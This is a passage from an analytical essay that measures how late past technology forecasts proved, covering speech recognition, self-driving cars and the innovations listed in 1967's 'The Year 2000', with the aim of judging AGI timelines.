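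A correction for past delays would have been largest in 2009, just before the delays shrank. Between 1997 and 2009, the longest run of delays in the surveys, the median date moved 18 years later, to 2028. At that pace it would have reached 2046 by 2021, but the median in 2021 was 2030.

The "never" answers are also relevant to the argument for moving dates earlier. In 2009, 56 percent of respondents thought that people would never create most text by speaking. Only 5 percent thought so in 2021, although the median date was still 2050. Researchers had become much surer that the change would happen, but they didn't expect it soon.

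### Fixed slips and fixed ratios

The 2021 respondents' median dates for three of the original statements were close to 2021. The table uses these medians as the dates of arrival. Its last two columns test two corrections to the 1997 forecasts, one adding the average slip of 18 years and the other multiplying the lead time by the average ratio of 5.

| Statement | 1997 date | 2021 date | Slip | Slip ratio | Adding 18 years | Multiplying by 5 |
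|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2020 | 20 years | 7.7 | 2018 | 2012 |
| Most telephone menus accept speech | 2002 | 2021 | 19 years | 4.8 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Voice control is common at home | 2007 | 2022 | 15 years | 2.5 | 2025 | 2047 |

Adding the same delay to every forecast gets within three years of the actual date each time. Multiplying every predicted wait by the same factor puts dictation 8 years too early and voice control at home 25 years too late. The delays are similar in years, but the highest ratio of actual to predicted wait is three times the lowest, so these forecasts provide no stable multiplier.

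Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because statements chosen for coming true around 2021 will all have waits of about 24 years, whatever the researchers predicted, and the shortest forecast will have the highest ratio. A fairer comparison includes the other statements, even though most of them had not come true by 2021. The next table uses respondents' forecasts made in 2021 in place of the real dates. It leaves out two statements that most respondents in 1997 thought would never come true, including one that the world would need no more speech research.

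| Statement | 1997 date | 2021 date | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People normally book flights by voice over the phone | 2007 | 2030 | 23 years | 3.3 |
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | 2007 | 2030 | 23 years | 3.3 |
| TV captions are automatic everywhere | 2010 | 2025 | 15 years | 2.2 |
| Public proceedings are transcribed automatically | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years | 1.4 |
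| Machines transcribe as accurately as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 10 years | 1.4 |
| A court rejects a recording that might be synthetic | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | 1.2 |
| A machine goes unnoticed in a ten-minute phone call | 2050 | 2030 | −20 years | 0.6 |

Across all ten statements, neither the slip nor the ratio is constant. Forecasts with lead times of up to 10 years slipped by 15 to 23 years, those with 23-year lead times slipped by 5 to 10, and the one with a 53-year lead time now looks too late. When the predicted wait was ten years longer, the actual or expected wait was only about a year and a half longer. The researchers could partly tell near developments from distant ones, but they greatly exaggerated the gaps between them. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy of pulling each estimate towards the class average suits that error better than adding a fixed number of years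 or multiplying by a fixed factor. However, the gaps may be larger than the 2021 dates suggest, because respondents like round numbers and five of the ten medians are exactly 2030.

The median slip ratio for the ten statements is about 2.3, which supports moving dates later, not just widening the range around them. The same calculation gives 2.4 for the forecasts from 2003, but only 1.3 for those from 2009 and 1.0 for those from 2015, so a multiplier based on the first two surveys would have been too large for the later ones.

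Some of that fall may not be real, because most of the 2021 dates are forecasts, and two surveys taken six years apart can agree and both be wrong. The ratios for the three statements that had roughly come true by 2021 are a better guide. They also fell, from 7.7, 4.8 and 2.5 for the 1997 forecasts to 1.8, 2.0 and 1.2 for the 2009 forecasts.

A forecaster in 2009 could have known only how overdue each forecast already was, not these final ratios. By then, PC dictation had taken at least four times as long as predicted. Multiplying the new six-year forecast by four gives 2033, which is 13 years too late. For telephone menus and voice control at home, the same method gives 2023 and 2022, within two years of the dates respondents gave in 2021. This correction therefore worked in two of the three cases and failed badly in the one with the longest delay.

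### Available or in use

These ratios also depend on what counts as arrival. The statement about dictation requires only that most new PCs have it, and Microsoft launched Windows Vista with built-in speech recognition in January 2007. If dictation arrived then, the slip is 7 years instead of 20 and the ratio is 3.3 instead of 7.7. Yet the 2009 respondents, who answered almost three years after the launch, gave a median of 2015. They may have been thinking of dictation that people would actually use. In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates talks about speech recognition again*, Gates said that millions of users love features like it but only a small percentage use them.

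Speech recognition in telephone menus was late, however the forecast is interpreted. In a 2012 survey listed in Moore's timeline, only 18 percent of contact centres with automated menus combined them with speech recognition, ten years after most were forecast to do so.

The forecast that people would book flights by voice may have been wrong about direction. Over the first four surveys, the median predicted date moved from 2007 to 2032, and the share of respondents answering "never" rose from 5 to 41 percent. In their earlier paper of the same title, which covers those surveys, Moore and Marxer report that respondents considered websites easier to use for this task, a problem that better speech recognition would not have solved. Many respondents also commented that speech technology might become available but go unused because people had something faster or more private.

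### The ten-minute phone call

One forecast erred in the other direction. In 1997, 2003 and 2009, the median date for a system that could talk on the phone for more than ten minutes without the caller realizing it was a machine was 2050, and about a third of respondents answered "never". The median fell to 2035 in 2015 and 2030 in 2021, when nobody answered "never".

In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a telephone system convincing enough to raise concerns about deceiving people. In 2026, commercial AI systems can hold an open-ended spoken conversation for ten minutes, in voices that listeners can mistake for a person's. The statement requires only that such a call be possible, so one unsuspecting caller would be enough. If 2026 counts as the arrival, the wait was 29 years instead of the forecast 53, a slip ratio of about 0.5. Multiplying the forecast wait by 2.3 would have put the arrival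 around 2119.

The forecasts that ran latest were mostly about adoption, such as what most PCs have, what most telephone menus accept, and how people normally book flights. The telephone call forecast, which came true early, was only about what a machine can do. AGI dates from company heads are usually also about what a machine can do, so delays in adoption may be a poor guide to them. But one forecast that came true early is weak evidence for this distinction, and Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which was also about ability, came true 30 years late.

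### Human parity in 2016 or 2030

Researchers can also disagree about whether a machine has acquired an ability. In January 2016, Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that parity with humans would come within three years. It took less than one year by the company's own test. That October, a Microsoft team reported that its system transcribed a standard set of recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers.

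In both 2015 and 2021, survey respondents predicted that speech recognition would match the average human transcriber in 2030. The 1997 forecast of 2020 was four years too late by Microsoft's test, but ten years too early by the 2021 respondents' estimate.

Moore and Marxer do not report why the 2021 respondents chose 2030, but the wording of the statement is a likely reason. It does not limit the comparison to telephone calls, so a strict reader could require a machine to cope with strong accents, background noise and several people talking at once. Respondents in 2015 had already noted that some companies claimed human-level results "on particular tasks".

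Moore compared the two kinds of progress by finding how much noise would make a human listener do as badly as the machine. On that scale, speech recognition improved by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but by only 0.2 overall. A company that picks one task can therefore announce parity long before a machine matches people at transcription in general.

### Kurzweil and Gates

Six of the statements added in 2003 came from books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The specialists' median date that year was later than his for all six, by between one and 91 years. Kurzweil expected people to create most text by speech by 2009, while the specialists' median date was 2100. His latest dates were in 2019, but respondents to the final survey in 2021 still put all six developments in the future.

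The specialists' more cautious forecasts were not always more accurate than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages in the 2000s, and the specialists expected them in 2030. Microsoft released a preview of Skype Translator, which translates spoken conversations, at the end of 2014. If that counts as a translating telephone, Kurzweil was about five years too early and the specialists were 16 years too late. If the 2021 respondents' date of 2034 proves right, he was about 25 years too early and they were four years too early.

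Bill Gates is closer to today's company heads, because he was forecasting technology that his own company was spending heavily to build. In *Remarks by Bill Gates* (Gates, 1997), he called progress on speech and handwriting disappointing, then predicted that these technologies would be getting into Windows within five years. Speech recognition came with Vista after a little over nine years, 1.9 times as long as he had predicted. In the same month, he gave himself ten years to make "perfected" speech recognition a standard part of the interface, according to Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008). Vista met that deadline only on a loose reading of "perfected". At a demonstration in 2006, the software transcribed "Dear Mom" as "Dear Aunt" and then failed to delete the mistake.

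In February 2008, Gates told students at Carnegie Mellon University that within five years people would make more searches by speech than by keyboard. Around 2016, people made 20 percent of searches in Google's Android app by voice, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Correction*. Digital Watch's *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users* reports that in 2026 Google put voice and image searches together at just over one in six of its American searches. The forecast has still not come true after at least 3.6 times as long as Gates expected, and it may never come true if people prefer to type.

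In the same *College Tour* talk, Gates (2008) joked that computer scientists had missed the date for good speech recognition by only "a couple of decades or so". He knew about the field's record of lateness and still named a date that was much too early. This is a reason to doubt that company heads already allow for past delays when they announce dates.

But not all of Gates's forecasts were late. InternetNews' *2014* reports that in 2004 he predicted that within ten years people would dictate to their PCs and talk with their phones. Siri was answering questions on phones less than eight years later. He also named so many dates that one was likely to be close. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, reproduces a list of the years Gates had given since 1997 for mainstream speech recognition, which range from 2001 to 2015. Anyone calculating his slip ratio could get almost any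 answer by choosing which forecast to start from.

### Weak points in the data, and the 2027 survey

Only 21 people answered in 2021, although many attended the workshop online. The fall in "never" answers from 17 to 2 percent could partly reflect who chose to reply. About 60 percent of the 2021 respondents gave their names, compared with 11 percent in 2015, and sceptics may be less willing to be named. With so few respondents, a few different answers could also move a median by several years.

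The 1997 figure for television captions contains a misprint. Both of Moore and Marxer's papers give the median as 2010 and describe it as 3 years ahead, but 2010 was 13 years ahead. The slip ratio is 2.2 if the median was 2010, but 9.3 if it was 3 years ahead, in 2000. Moore's earlier paper gives only the mean, 2031, and the latest answer, 3001. That one answer would have raised the mean by about 13 years, so the others averaged around 2018. That average fits a median of 2010 much better than one of 2000, as does the 2003 median of 2012.

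The next survey is due in 2027. In 2021, respondents dated eight statements to 2025 or 2026, including automatic television captions, the court case about a synthetic voice and speech recognition on every mobile device. If the 2027 respondents say that most of these came true on time, recent speech forecasts need no correction. If they give dates around 2030, the predicted developments are taking about twice as long as forecast. If they give dates in the 2040s, the fixed delay of almost two decades has returned. Some of the answers can be checked without relying on respondents' opinions, such as whether a court has rejected such a recording.

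## When did the capability arrive? Self-driving cars

Microsoft and the speech researchers put the arrival of human-level transcription 14 years apart. Self-driving cars leave even more room for disagreement, because the term can mean a taxi that works in one suburb or a private car that needs no driver anywhere. As of late 2026, Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, gives more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week, but nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Whether the people who promised self-driving cars in the 2010s were early, late or wrong so far therefore depends on which kind of car they meant.

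### What the industry promised

On 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars on public roads, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the ceremony. In eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*, he says you can "count on one hand the number of years" before "ordinary people can experience this". The World (2016) reports him saying that the cars could be functional and safe on public streets within five years. According to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), he predicted that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. These accounts give two deadlines, 2017 and 2022, and four descriptions of what would happen by then, including the one in the eTeknix headline.

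In October 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, gave a four-year timeline for a car that people could buy. His son was 12, and Californians can get a driving licence at 16. "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license," he said. A goal is weaker than a forecast, but Fortune (2015) reported his as a timetable and noted that most car executives expected to wait a decade or more.

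Some carmakers soon named earlier dates. In August 2016 Ford said it intended to have a fully autonomous car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in high-volume ride-hailing service in 2021. In 2017 Rodney Brooks copied a list of such forecasts from a website that tracked them. Audi's date for full autonomy was 2017 and Jaguar Land Rover's was 2024. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of the 20 forecasts had passed, and Brooks judged that none had come true.

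Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in April 2019 that there would be a million autonomous Tesla taxis on the road by the end of 2020. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalls that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every such taxi in existence on 31 December 2020, but there were none on that date.

Urmson had left Google by then to found another self-driving company, Aurora. In June 2019 he expected small-scale deployment, which he defined as "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles", within five years. He thought the cars would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. His is the only forecast here with separate dates for small-scale deployment and general use.

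### Three arrival dates

The easiest criterion to meet is a driverless taxi service open to the public in one area. Waymo opened one in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. According to an article quoted by MishTalk, Waymo had started driverless rides there in 2019, in parts of Chandler, Mesa and Tempe, but only for members of its early rider programme. If those rides count, the capability arrived a year earlier.

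A stricter criterion is that such a service operates at scale in many cities. If "many" means ten, Waymo met that part in 2026, having ended 2025 with five cities. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), while Aguilar Prieto (2026) gives 13 operating areas (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). "At scale" is also debatable. Brooks puts Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco at about 4,000 and calls that tiny compared with the number of cars in the city (*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*).

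The hardest of the three is a private car that drives itself anywhere, which engineers call Level 5. A Level 4 car also needs no human to take over, but it may be limited to certain areas and weather. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5, and as of December 2026 nobody sells a Level 5 car.

The table applies each criterion to six of the forecasts. Each cell gives the slip in years, then the slip ratio. Musk's forecast had a lead time of only 20 months, so his figures are calculated from months, with mid-2026 as the date for ten cities. The others are calculated from calendar years.

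| Forecast | Date named | Public taxi in one area (2020) | Taxis in ten cities (2026) | Private car, anywhere (not reached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012, "one hand" | 2017 | 3; 1.6 | 9; 2.8 | at least 9; 2.8 |
| Brin, 2012, "within a decade" | 2022 | −2; 0.8 | 4; 1.4 | at least 4; 1.4 |
| Urmson, 2015 | 2019 | 1; 1.3 | 7; 2.8 | at least 7; 2.8 |
| Ford, 2016 | 2021 | −1; 0.8 | 5; 2.0 | at least 5; 2.0 |
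| Musk, 2019 | end of 2020 | −0.2; 0.9 | 5.5; 4.3 | at least 5.9; 4.5 |
| Urmson, 2019 | 2024 | −4; 0.2 | 2; 1.4 | at least 2; 1.4 |

Depending on the criterion, Brin's first forecast was three years late, was almost a decade late, or is still pending. The median slip ratio for all six forecasts is about 0.85 by the first criterion and 2.4 by the second. Adjusting new industry forecasts by the first ratio would leave them roughly where they are, while using the second would more than double every predicted wait. Six famous forecasts are too few for a reliable multiplier, but even with a longer list, the multiplier would still depend on the criterion.

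### Matching the criterion to the words

Some results in the table are absurd. By the first criterion, Musk's forecast came true two months early, although he promised a million self-driving Teslas and a small Waymo service in Arizona met the criterion. A scorer has to start from what each forecaster promised.

Brin's "ordinary people can experience this" fits the first criterion well, so that forecast was about three years late. Urmson's 2015 forecast was for a car that people could buy, which fits the third criterion, so it is still pending. His 2019 forecast came true about on time. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024 (Brooks 2025), which would have taken at least several hundred cars. Musk's million taxis have not arrived. Brin's "commercially available" could mean a ride that people can pay for, which came early, or a car that they can own, which has not come. MPR News also reports that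 Google planned to work with carmakers instead of building its own cars, which slightly favours the second reading.

Ford's forecast was about its own car, so it failed, even though other companies' robotaxis reached the public at about the time Ford named. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors closed its own robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending $10 billion. A company head who says that something will exist by 2021 may be right about the field but wrong about the company, so the score depends on whose success counts.

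Repeated forecasts are even harder to score. In October 2024 Musk said that Tesla expected to start "fully autonomous unsupervised" driving in Texas and California the next year. By Brooks's count, this was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had predicted this milestone for the following year. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's driverless taxis all had a human inside or in a car right behind. The slip ratio is at least 11 counting from the first of those forecasts and at least 1.5 counting from the latest. As with Gates and speech recognition, the scorer has to choose a starting year before looking at the answer, or score every repetition.

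### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

The same month, Waymo reported that its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found a smaller difference of 68 percent, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less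 often than human drivers* (2026).

In 2012 Brin also said that self-driving cars would be "far safer than human-driven cars". He gave no date, so the claim can be checked only for direction, and the crash figures support it where Waymo operates. As recently as January 2025, however, Brooks wrote that real data did not support the promise of greater safety.

Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers only California, but Waymo also paused its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still offers rides on city streets.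 Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no timetable.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of construction zones, then resumed them later in the year. A capability can therefore arrive, disappear, return and disappear again within about a year. CRPS and most other ways of scoring dates assume that a capability stays once it has arrived. A forecast about freeways could be scored against the first driverless ride or against the first uninterrupted year of service, which has not happened yet.

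### Brooks's categories

The sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny, and Brooks's long list of January 2018 is the best to check. In his list, "NET 2032" means no earlier than 2032, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date. For example, he expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031. Each year he marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

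Five of his predictions concern driverless taxis. The last column of the table shows their status if services that use remote human help, such as Waymo's, count.

| Service | Brooks's date | Outcome if remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| In a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | NET 2022 (2021 in his later tables) | Accurate: Cruise began charging for night rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
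| In a major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point in a limited area | NET 2032 | Too pessimistic: Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| In 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Accurate: 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Pending, probably accurate |
| On all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Pending |

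Brooks did much better than the carmakers even on this loose criterion, with one clear miss out of five and two predictions still pending. The miss was large, though, because the service arrived after 6 years and he had expected it to take at least 14, a slip ratio of at most about 0.4.

Brooks's record also benefits from the form of his predictions. A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes too soon. Someone who said in 2018 that nothing on the list would happen before 2022 would be right about everything that still hasn't happened. In 2022 Brooks began marking some of his technically correct predictions as too optimistic, including one about special freeway lanes for driverless cars, which nobody was building. He asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that things would not happen soon when no one was working on them.

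### "Hemming and hawing"

In January 2025 Brooks added a fourth verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something he had said would take much longer seems to have arrived, but the underlying achievement is not what everyone expected. He meant services that appear to run without people but rely on human help that the companies do not disclose. He applied the verdict to the one taxi prediction he would otherwise have had to mark as a clear miss. He wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 or later, but that it had "humans in the loop".

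Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Other staff look at a car's camera images and give the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

An obvious objection is that Brooks changed his criterion after Waymo had met it. The label appeared seven years after the prediction, when the service was already running. It also doesn't specify how much help is too much. Even if all American cars drove themselves and needed help only once every thousand miles, a determined sceptic could still call them "not driverless", because Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day and there would be about 9 million requests for help.

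In Brooks's defence, his objection to remote humans predates 2025. In 2018 he wrote that people would try to claim that his predicted events had already happened, and that he would have to argue back. In January 2019, before Waymo had opened a driverless service to anyone, he added a note that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely".

But that note rules out remote driving, and by Brooks's own account Waymo's staff don't steer or brake. They give advice, such as to move into the next lane and go around a parked truck, and the car carries it out. Brooks says this falls short of Level 4, but it doesn't under the engineering standard that defines the levels, whose 2021 edition treats remote advice as separate from driving. His claim that the help is undisclosed is also doubtful, because in the same 2025 post he writes both that the companies "never disclose"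 the humans and that they "do acknowledge" them. The companies do not publish how often the cars need help, which he puts at once every mile or two.

Brooks could have made a stronger case with the criterion he set in 2018, when he wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test was whether the owners of driverless taxis were making money. In January 2026 he put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, and a year earlier he had estimated its total spending at well over $10 billion. He could have used those figures to argue that the 2032 milestone was still pending, without mentioning remote staff.

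### What the promises covered

Testing either side's definition requires going back to the promises. The industry promised passengers a car that would take them somewhere with nobody at the wheel. Brin listed blind, disabled, elderly and drunk people among those who would benefit. A blind passenger in San Francisco gets that benefit whether or not someone in an office sometimes tells the car to change lanes. Judged by that promise, Waymo delivered, and Brooks's date of 2032 was too late.

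Investors and city planners heard a different promise, that taxis would become much cheaper because they would need no human labour. Brooks has a strong case here. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes sent staff a confirmation request first, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service. The fleet still depends on human helpers, so the forecast that it would replace human labour has only partly come true.

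The same service can therefore count as arrived for one forecast and not for another. In July 2026, Brooks loosened the test for his prediction about 50 cities. He said he had originally meant "really driverless" but would now count services with remote help, though not those with a safety driver in the front. That change made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He still marked it as correct 18 months early, because he did not believe Waymo could go from ten cities to fifty in 2027.

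Even that relaxed version is ambiguous, because "city" could mean a municipality or a metropolitan area. Phoenix, Mesa and Chandler are in one metropolitan area, but each is among the 100 biggest American cities, so counting by city limits would bring Waymo closer to fifty.

### Who gains from a loose criterion

Nobody can score a forecast's timing without first defining what counts as arrival, and both enthusiasts and sceptics have reasons to leave the definition open. An enthusiast who promised self-driving cars by 2020 can point to the small service in the Phoenix suburbs and claim to have been right. If that service had failed, they could have said the forecast was about technical ability. A sceptic who said self-driving cars were decades away can point out that no private car drives itself everywhere, and can keep making that argument even after most people no longer need a private car.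 Car executives who in 2015 expected self-driving cars to take a decade or more were too pessimistic about taxis but have so far been right about cars for sale.

Vagueness helps forecasters most after the event, when they can choose the reading that suits them. It also distorts the evidence for all three ways of adjusting a date. Someone who wants to move new forecasts later can measure old ones against ten cities or Level 5. Someone who wants to move them earlier can treat Waymo's first public rides as proof that the enthusiasts were right. Someone who wants to widen the range may mistake uncertainty about what a forecast meant for uncertainty about the technology. Brin's ten-year forecast was anywhere from two years early to more than four years late, depending on what "commercially available" means. More careful wording would have removed that spread, which doesn't measure how unpredictable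 the technology was.

### Wording that would have settled it

In 2012 Brin could have said something like this:

> By the end of 2017, any adult will be able to use an app to buy a ride between any two addresses in one American city of more than 500,000 people, with nobody else in the car. The car may stop up to two blocks from the address. Staff elsewhere may advise the car but may not steer or brake. The service must then run for a year without a break of more than a week. State ride records will be used to judge whether the forecast came true.

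Each clause addresses a dispute that later arose. The phrase "any adult" means that rides by Waymo's early riders don't count. The two-block allowance addresses Brooks's complaint that Waymo rarely drops him at his house. Requiring a year of service excludes short-lived launches, and naming the records in advance stops either side from choosing its own evidence.

The sentence about staff matters most, and it has to either allow or forbid remote advice outright. A limit such as one request per hundred miles would leave the forecast undecided for as long as companies kept their request rates private. If advice is allowed, Waymo's San Francisco service met the description in June 2024, and the following year of operation confirmed it, so the forecast came true seven years late, with a slip ratio of 2.4. If advice is forbidden, the forecast is still pending and has already taken at least 2.8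 times as long as Brin expected.

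## How many predicted technologies never came? Scored lists of old forecasts

Speech recognition and self-driving cars are the standard examples of late forecasts because they more or less came true. Luu recalls that in 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean long before 2000. That hasn't happened, and nobody cites it as a forecast that was right about everything but the date.

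Suppose people made 100 technology forecasts in 1970, of which 45 came true on time, 20 came true late and 35 never did. A historian who starts from today's technologies and looks for early predictions of them will find only the 65 that came true. She would find the same 65 if there had been 350 failures. She can work out how late the late ones were, but not what share of all the forecasts came true. For that she needs a list written before the outcomes were known, with the failures still on it.

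People forget successful predictions too. Gavin Leech, whose firm Arb Research scored several hundred old predictions by science fiction writers, says he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name. A scorer therefore has to check every item, including those that sound silly.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported how many had arrived.

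*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong" and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate.

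About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so a forecaster could ask what people would do with more of it.

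That is encouraging for forecasts of AGI, which also concern computing. But one of the panel's four favourite forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", and businesses already used computers in 1967. Forecasting the spread of a known machine is easier than forecasting a new ability.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker than a 90 percent hit rate, but a second list in the book makes that unlikely. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Those odds imply probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have given the innovations on the main list probabilities above 83 percent.

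If the forecasters gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90 percent chance, their average Brier score was 0.45. Someone who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

### The misses, a quarter of a century later

Albright's panel could not know which of the roughly 55 misses would come true after 2002, and its average ratings don't separate late forecasts from wrong ones. A forecast averages 3 whether all eight experts choose "not yet" or four call it a good prediction that has come true and four call it just wrong.

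The table shows the status of eight of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as of late 2026. All eight had a lead time of 33 years, so any forecast still pending has a slip ratio of at least 1.8.

| Forecast for 2000 | Position in late 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable boosters for economical space launches | Arrived in 2017 | 1.5 |
| Relatively effective appetite and weight control | Arrived in 2021 | 1.6 |
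| Commercial extraction of oil from shale | Arrived around 2010, if fracking counts | 1.3 |
| Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence | Effective in part, but not inexpensive | at least 1.8 |
| Permanent crewed bases in orbit and on the Moon | In orbit only | at least 1.8 |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Not arrived | at least 1.8 |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Not arrived | at least 1.8 |
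| Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining | Tried and abandoned | none |

The first two forecasts came true, but late. The space shuttle's boosters were recoverable from 1981, but its launches were never cheap. SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in 2017 and built a business on reusing them. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, after a trial in which patients lost about 15 percent of their body weight.

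Oil from shale is harder to score. In 1967 the usual plan was to mine a rock called oil shale and heat it until it gave off oil. Estonia had done this since the 1920s, so the forecast, taken literally, could be scored as already true when Kahn and Wiener made it. The American boom came from fracking, which cracks deep shale with high-pressure fluid to release oil that is already there. Kahn and Wiener were right that shale would become a source of oil, but they probably expected a different method. *The Folly of Forecasting Future Tech Innovations and Professions* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016) quotes a passage that ranks fracking and the smartphone as the decade's two most important innovations for the economy.

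The forecasts of missile defence and permanent bases have each come true only in part so far. Few of the more than 100 ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April 2024 got through, but some of the interceptors cost millions of dollars each. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000, but nobody has lived on the Moon. A scorer who requires every part of a forecast to come true marks both as pending, while one who scores the parts separately gives each forecast half a point.

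Nobody has made a person hibernate. The closest medicine has come to routine use is cooling unconscious patients by a few degrees for a day or so after a cardiac arrest.

The forecast about nuclear explosives failed for a different reason. Soviet engineers set off more than 100 for civil purposes between 1965 and 1988, including some to put out burning gas wells, and the United States ran its own tests until the 1970s. The method could work, but it left radioactive contamination and hindered arms control. More time would not have solved these problems, so no multiplier would have made the forecast correct. *Futurism's Track Record* warns that a successful prototype may never make commercial sense or become popular.

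On a generous count, three of the eight arrived late, two arrived in part and three did not arrive. The eight are not a fair sample of the misses, because four of them (both kinds of hibernation, the explosives and missile defence) are the panel's lowest-rated forecasts, while the rockets and the weight-loss drug are famous successes.

The effect on the whole list could still be large. If a quarter of the 55 misses have arrived by now, Kahn and Wiener were right about direction about 59 times out of 100. If half have arrived, they were right about 73 times. Even without the deadline, their 90 percent confidence scores better than a flat 50 percent only if more than 70 of the forecasts come true.

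### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kahn and Wiener gave all their forecasts the same date, but most of the predictions that Arb Research scored for Karnofsky had no clear date. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and searched them by computer and by hand for predictions. Where a prediction had no date, Arb generally gave it the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. Contractors then helped score the results, and Arb offered readers $5 for every spreadsheet cell they got it to correct.

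The table covers predictions with a lead time of 30 years or more. The last two columns show how much the results depend on the middle category.

| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate leaving those out | Hit rate counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

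All three predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than how it would affect the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, Asimov was right on 73 percent of his capability predictions and 32 percent of the rest. Clarke's rates were 51 and 40 percent, and Heinlein's were 41 and 19 percent. A company head who names a year for AGI is also predicting a capability, so the capability rates are the better comparison, although Asimov's is based on only 15 predictions.

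Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table can be used to assess timing, because only those were difficult, concerned a capability and came with a definite date. Eleven were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous or near misses.

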